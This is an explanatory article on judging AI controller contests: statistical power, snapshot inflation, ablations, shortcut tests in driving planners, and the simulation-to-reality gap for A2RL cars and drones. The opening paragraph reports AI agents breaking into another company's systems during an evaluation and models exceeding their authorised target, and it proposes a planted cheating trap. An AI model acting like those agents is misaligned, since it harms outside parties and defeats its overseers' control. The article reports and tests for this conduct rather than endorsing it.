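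If a contest uses an old game, a model with network access may find a past winner's code and submit it, in which case the contest tests its ability to search the web. A connected model may also do harm outside the contest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That result is encouraging, but it comes from the developer's own test, and an organiser shouldn't rely on a model's restraint where blocking the connection would be enough.

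Organisers can test whether their checks enforce the cheating rule by planting an opportunity to cheat before any prize is at stake. For example, they might leave a file of expected results where a model can find it, forbid its use in the instructions, and make some of the results wrong in recognisable ways. A program that reproduces those errors has almost certainly used the file, so the checks should flag it.

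## Judging what a win shows about a learned controller

A contest without cheating can still produce a misleading winner. The winning controller may have been lucky, may have won more through its makers' engineering than its training, or may rely on conditions that exist only in the contest. A judge can check for all three, starting with reruns in the simulator and ending with tests on real machines. It makes sense to do the reruns first because they take few resources, and a lead that vanishes on a rerun needs no further explanation.

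### How many matches to run

Suppose one entry wins a share p of its matches against another. To tell this from an even contest, a judge needs about

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

matches. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference between two equal entries at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For an entry that wins 55 per cent of the time, n is about 780. Most finals are far shorter:

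| Share of matches the better entry wins | Matches needed | Its chance of winning a best-of-nine final |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 62% |
| 60% | 194 | 73% |
| 70% | 47 | 90% |

Luck in the game increases the number of matches a judge needs. If a coin toss in effect decides half of the matches, an entry that wins 60 per cent of the others wins only 55 per cent overall, and the judge needs four times as many matches. Tao points out in *AI Competition Design*, a talk based on the Lux AI strategy contest, that a game which favours neither side needs fewer matches to rank its entries. He also recommends deterministic games because other people can reproduce the results. But if the controllers are also deterministic, replaying a match from the same position gives the same result, so the judge needs 780 different starting positions.

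### More tracks before more laps

Repeated runs on the same track have a similar weakness, because they reveal little about how a controller would drive on another one. If a judge wants to know about tracks in general, the standard error of a controller's average score is

√(s_t²/T + s_r²/N),

where s_t is the standard deviation between tracks, s_r the standard deviation between runs on one track, T the number of tracks and N the total number of races.

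If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between tracks and 2 points between runs, 24 races on three tracks give a standard error of √(25/3 + 4/24), or 2.9 points. The same number of races on 12 tracks gives √(25/12 + 4/24), or 1.5 points. No matter how many more races are run on the same three tracks, the error stays at about 2.9 points, because extra races shrink only the second term.

When two entries drive the same tracks, the judge should use the difference between their scores on each track. A slippery track that lowers both scores by ten points doesn't change that difference. The differences can still vary widely, because some tracks suit one entry better than the other. In the 2011 car races, for example, Mr. Racer won one track and came sixth on another.

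A claim about a training method also needs repeated training, because two networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights can differ noticeably. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained each version of their driving planner three times and tested each trained network three times. On CARLA's long validation routes, the networks' scores had a mean of 28.6 points and a standard deviation of 2.9. A contest entry is usually a single trained network, so its win is much weaker evidence about the training method than about that network.

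### The best of sixteen snapshots

Entrants save many versions of a controller during training and submit the one that scored best. Some of that score is luck. Suppose 16 snapshots are equally good and each gets one test, with random noise of standard deviation σ. The best result will on average lie about zσ above their true level, where z is the point on the normal curve that has a fraction

(16 − 0.375)/(16 + 0.25) = 0.962

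of the curve below it. That makes z about 1.8. With noise of 2 points, the chosen snapshot looks about 3.5 points better than it is. With 100 snapshots, z rises to 2.5.

The inflation is smaller if the snapshots differ in true strength, because the best score then more often belongs to a strong snapshot. If their true strengths vary as much as the noise, the inflation falls to about 1.25σ. AAArena's practice of keeping the best of up to 16 evaluations should therefore inflate ratings less than it would if the snapshots were equally strong.

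Choosing the snapshot with the best score inflates that score. Running the snapshot again on fresh conditions and reporting only the new score corrects this. Organisers should do the same for the contest winner, because choosing the best of 16 equally good entries also inflates the winner's score.

### What the learning contributed

If the lead survives, it may still come from engineering work rather than the learning method. A winning team has also written software to process sensor data, fixed bugs and spent weeks on tuning. In the 2007 car race, a hand-tuned controller narrowly beat learned ones, and the organisers thought such work mattered more than the choice of method.

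A recent drone race shows how much of a winning system can lie outside the learned controller. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won the main event of a contest run by the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), a series for driverless cars and drones. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone. The team used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small neural network, with three layers of 64 neurons, that sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

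That network needed to know where the drone was. A second network picked out the gates in the camera image, and a filter combined their positions with a model of the drone's motion and readings from its motion sensor. Crashes and repairs shifted the camera slightly, so after each one the team flew a lap with a slower, safer control network. They then worked out the camera's new angle by comparing where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have appeared. *SkyDreamer* (2025), a paper on flying racing drones directly from camera images, notes that champion drones such as this one depend on accurately mapped tracks, gates of known size, precise camera calibration and hand-tuned filters.

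All the teams flew the same model of drone, so differences in drone design do not explain the result. But a rival team could have trained an equally good control network and lost because the camera angle on its drone was off by a degree.

The cleanest way to isolate the learning method is to swap it between teams. In this invented example, Team A beats Team B by 90 points to 80, and a judge then tests the two missing combinations:

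| | Team A's learning method | Team B's learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's other software | 90 | 88 |
| Team B's other software | 82 | 80 |

Team A's learning method is worth two points here, and its other software is worth eight. If Team A's method had scored only 70 in Team B's system, the judge would have learned that the method's value depends on the rest of the system and can't be described by a single number.

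Teams seldom exchange software, so researchers more often use an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component and measure the change. To isolate the learning method, they should replace the learning algorithm with a standard one and keep the sensors, available actions, reward and training budget the same. They also need to retune the rest of the system, because its makers tuned it for the original component and a replacement tested without retuning will look worse than it is.

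Ablations can show that a seemingly minor design choice matters a lot. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared nine versions of their planner, which all learned by imitating the same expert and differed only in how they represented the intended path and generated the points along it. Their scores differed significantly, and a simple linear layer generally produced the points better than a more complex recurrent network.

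A common baseline helps show whether a team won because its method was better or because it made more training runs. The organisers supply a standard learned controller, and someone other than the winner tunes it with as many runs as the winner used. Entrants therefore have to record how many runs they made, including the failures.

### Moving the roadworks

A controller can consistently score well by relying on features of the test that are unrelated to the task. Held-out routes expose this only if they lack those features. A judge can check for it more directly by changing one thing in a scene and seeing whether the controller responds sensibly.

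Gerstenecker and colleagues did this with PlanT 2.0, the planner from the ablation above. It receives a list of objects with their exact positions instead of camera images, so the researchers could move one object and leave everything else unchanged. PlanT 2.0 set a record for learned planners on Bench2Drive's short routes. It also scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, a set of medium-length routes without the newer staged situations, where its own expert scored 73.

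The altered scenes gave a different impression:

| Change to the scene | Sensible response | What PlanT 2.0 planned |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane, or to the side of the road | Carry on | Swerved as if they blocked its lane |
| Cones removed, warning sign left in the lane | Go round the sign | Ignored it |
| Car placed much closer to the roadworks | Turn out more sharply | Kept its usual gentle curve, into the obstacle |
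| Car turned by 10 to 15 degrees or more, with traffic coming the other way | Wait | Drove on at normal speed |
| Car placed less than 6 metres from a parked car that was about to pull out | Stay slow | Drove at 36 km/h |
| Speed limit raised while a pedestrian crossed | Stop at the same safe distance | Stopped closer to the pedestrian |

Most of these mistakes come from the expert driver that PlanT 2.0 imitated. The expert passed an obstacle only when the road was clear, so in the training data a car at an angle always had a clear road ahead. The planner learned to treat its own angle as a signal to go. The expert also followed nearly the same curve around every obstacle, so the planner had no examples of a sharper one.

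The training data contained no crashes, either. After a collision, the planner often accelerated and hit something else. In CARLA this can even raise the score, because a car that pushes its way out of the wreckage can finish its route.

In most of these tests, the researchers placed the car in a chosen position and examined the path it planned. The results are convincing evidence that the shortcuts exist, and poor vision cannot be the cause because the planner had exact information about every object. They are weaker evidence of how often the shortcuts lead to accidents, since a car may rarely reach some of those positions on its own. Gerstenecker and colleagues also caution that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA or to the expert they used.

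The researchers also retrained the planner without data from the simulated town that contains all the validation routes. That town had supplied almost 40 per cent of the training data. The planner's score fell from 28.6 to 13.4, although it still completed 83.4 per cent of the distance, compared with 90.6 per cent before. The drop in score is several times larger than the variation between training runs, but its cause is less certain. The planner may have relied on knowing the town, or it may have suffered because the remaining data, which the team repeated to keep the total the same, was less varied. Removing an equal amount of data from other towns would help to separate the two explanations.

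A judge running such tests should write down the expected response to each change before seeing the results. The tests should include both changes that ought to alter the controller's behaviour and changes that ought not to, because a controller that swerves for everything would pass if every change were an obstacle in its lane.

### Comparing the winner's rank on another test

The winner's performance on a test that other people designed is also worth checking. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of two driving tests, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM gives a planner scenes from recorded driving and scores the four-second path it proposes for each on collisions, leaving the road, progress, safety margins and comfort. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner proposes. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives whole routes in traffic that reacts to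 it.

The researchers collected published results for 15 planners, eight of which had complete scores on both tests. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of planners and d is the difference between a planner's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means that both tests rank the planners in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For the overall NAVSIM score, the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90.

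The table also gives approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with Fisher's transformation, which is rough for a sample this small:

| NAVSIM measure | Correlation with Bench2Drive driving score | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Progress | 0.83 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
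| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 | −0.4 to 0.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that progress is the best single predictor of closed-loop driving and that collision avoidance is a much weaker one. With only eight planners, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether this is right. The collision scores also vary little, with all eight planners between 97.8 and 99.5, so they were unlikely to predict anything.

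An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's, did much worse. The paper gives a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score for seven planners, but recalculating it from the paper's printed scores gives −0.14. Neither is distinguishable from zero in a sample of seven.

The overall correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it arises mainly because both tests separate weak planners from strong ones. The two tests rank three of the 28 pairs of planners differently, and two of those three are among the six pairs formed by NAVSIM's top four. A contest judge usually chooses between entries near the top, where the two rankings agree least.

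Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Most of the Bench2Drive scores come from single runs, and the same planner's score can vary by around 5 points between runs. The three pairs whose order differs between the tests are 6.1, 7.1 and 9.4 points apart on Bench2Drive. If 5 points is the standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7, so repeated runs might reverse any of these gaps.

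The planners also differed in their sensors, networks and training data. Wang and colleagues note that the study shows only a correlation, and that improving a planner's NAVSIM progress might not improve its driving. They cite research by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, in which open-loop error closely tracked closed-loop failures, but only among planners with the same basic design. A team comparing versions of its own planner can therefore trust a quick open-loop test more than a judge comparing different teams' planners can.

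### Why a machine behaves differently from its simulator

Two simulated tests can agree and both be wrong about a real vehicle, partly because the simulated physics can be wrong. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, cite measurements in which tyre grip commonly varied by 50 per cent from one part of a race track to another. Their cars also had to start each session on cold tyres. Without aerodynamic downforce, a car's maximum speed through a bend is proportional to the square root of its grip. If a bend has 20 per cent less grip than in the simulator, a car that could take it at 200 kilometres an hour in simulation can manage only about 179 on the track.

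Real sensors fail in ways that are hard to reproduce. In the league's cars, engine vibration disturbs the motion sensors, and satellite positioning drops out on several sections of the Abu Dhabi track. The Delft team's drone received corrupted camera images and made turns so violent that they exceeded the range of its motion sensor. Processing also takes time. The network that detects other cars in Hoffmann and colleagues' system takes 19.8 milliseconds, during which a car at 70 metres a second travels 1.4 metres.

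Learned controllers are especially vulnerable to differences between the simulator and the real world, because training favours whatever works in the simulator. Teams in RoboCup's simulation league accidentally trained kicks that relied on a robot's legs passing through each other, which would fail immediately on a real robot.

Organisers can narrow the gap by adding realistic faults to the simulator. According to *Scalable Supervisory Architecture for Autonomous Race Cars* (2024), the Indy Autonomous Challenge added bad measurements and lost satellite signals to the final round of a simulated race in 2023, modelled on what had happened to real cars in an earlier race. This prepares entrants for known faults.

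### What carried over to the drones

Bahnam and colleagues trained a control network in simulation and then raced it, which allows an unusually direct comparison of simulated and real results. During training they randomly varied the simulated drone's physical properties, most by 40 or 50 per cent, so that the network could not depend on exact values. They prepared six networks for the contest, ranging from a cautious one that took about 23 seconds for two laps to an aggressive one that took about 16.

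The real times closely matched the average times in simulation, but the crash rates matched less well. Each network completed roughly 90 per cent of 100 simulated flights, but the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates, and those errors caused some of the real crashes.

Another study found the same weakness in simulated crash rates. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compares two drone controllers that never failed or collided in simulation. On real drones, one of them failed and collided substantially less often than the other. When every entry has a perfect safety record in the simulator, a judge can't use that record to choose the safest. The paper also reports that results against new opponents are hard to predict because they depend on how the other drone flies.

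The Delft drone also beat three human champions at the 2025 event, in one race each. An evenly matched drone would have had a one in eight chance of winning all three races, so the wins alone prove little. The times are better evidence. The drone finished its first two knockout races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time from the semi-finals onwards was 19.14 seconds. In the multi-drone race, it came third because it had no means of avoiding other drones.

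At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim beat a drone entered by TII Racing, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The best-of-nine final was tied at four wins each when the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover, according to the organisers' press release, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (ITWeb, 2026).

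Two equal opponents reach 4–4 in 27 per cent of such finals. If one opponent wins 60 per cent of races, the figure is still 23 per cent. The result therefore doesn't show whether the human or the drone was better, or whether they were equally good. It also shows nothing about training in simulation, because the press release does not explain how TII Racing trained its drone or why the drone hit the gate.

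### What simulation did for the cars at Imola

The league held its first car race outside Abu Dhabi at Imola in Italy on 5 September 2026. Because teams in the league write the software for identical cars, the race could have tested how well simulated training carries over to a real track, depending on how the teams had used their simulators.

The teams used simulators a lot. *A2RL's first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit* reports that they received a digital version of Imola for the league's simulator before the race, and had only ten days of testing on the real circuit. Il Messaggero's *A2RL* adds that engineers used simulated versions of several circuits to develop and check their algorithms, and that rain and hail disrupted the track tests. The organisers report more than 5,000 hours of "simulation testing and racing" across the whole series in 2025, but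 it is unclear how much of that was simulation.

But testing software in a simulator is different from training a driver there. Hoffmann and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), won the league's first car race in 2024 with a largely hand-designed system. A neural network helped detect other cars, but the racing line was calculated before the race, the planning software checked possible paths against a map of the available grip, and conventional controllers followed the chosen path. The team ran the whole system in simulation before taking it to the track, using a translation layer that let the core software work with either a simulator or the car.

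Another regular competitor, Unimore, worked in a similar way. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes how its engineers automated tests of their racing software, running it through simulated situations and producing reports. Researchers can also use track data to build a simulator. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one that researchers built from a real car's runs in Abu Dhabi, which they used to reproduce failures and compare versions of their software.

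The well-documented use of simulation for these cars is to find faults and tune software before scarce track time. It is unclear whether Kinetiz, the Emirati team that won at Imola, trained any part of its driver in a simulator. Until that is known, the race is not evidence for or against such training.

The result depended mostly on which cars kept running. TUM's car retired with a brake problem before the start. Unimore started from pole position, led the race and set the fastest lap, 1 minute 40 seconds, with PoliMOVE less than a second behind. Then one of Unimore's sensors failed and the car's safety system brought it to a sudden stop. PoliMOVE ran into it, which put both cars out and left two of the original five. Kinetiz won the 12-lap race by 10.963 seconds from Constructor Racing, according to Al Zaabi (2026), in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola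 debut*.

Kinetiz deserved the win because finishing is part of racing, but Unimore's software drove fastest. A single race with three retirements gives only a vague idea of how reliable any of the systems is.

The collision suggests a test that teams can run in simulation. They could make the leading car stop without warning at many points on the circuit and measure the shortest gap at which the following car avoids it. If two cars at the same speed can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap only as long as its reaction time. PoliMOVE's car hit the one in front, although a gap of a little under a second might be expected to be enough for a computer. PoliMOVE's car may have recognised the stop too late, or the leading car may have slowed more sharply than the car behind could.

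Comparisons with human drivers need similar care. Maher (2026), in *AI racing explained as 'robot' cars close in on F1 driver pace*, estimates that the driverless cars are one to five seconds a lap slower than human reference drivers in similar cars. This is a general estimate, not a measurement from Imola. Sports Illustrated's *A2RL* gives the gap as 0.850 seconds, down from nine seconds two years earlier, while EVs & Beyond gives 1.58 seconds.

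Part of the confusion may come from treating the gap between two cars on the track as the difference in their lap times. Khaleej Times (2025) describes a demonstration in which the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat started ten seconds behind a driverless car and had closed to within 1.5 seconds by the final lap. He had gained 8.5 seconds in total, so his average advantage per lap depends on how many laps they drove. Over five laps, for example, it would be 1.7 seconds.

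A fair comparison would put the human and the software in the same type of car on the same day, with similar tyres, and report the median of at least ten laps as well as the fastest. The team could then run the same version of its software on the simulated circuit, with and without added faults such as a blinded sensor. If the simulated lap times matched those on the track but the simulated car finished far more often, the team could use the simulator to improve speed but would have to measure reliability on the track.
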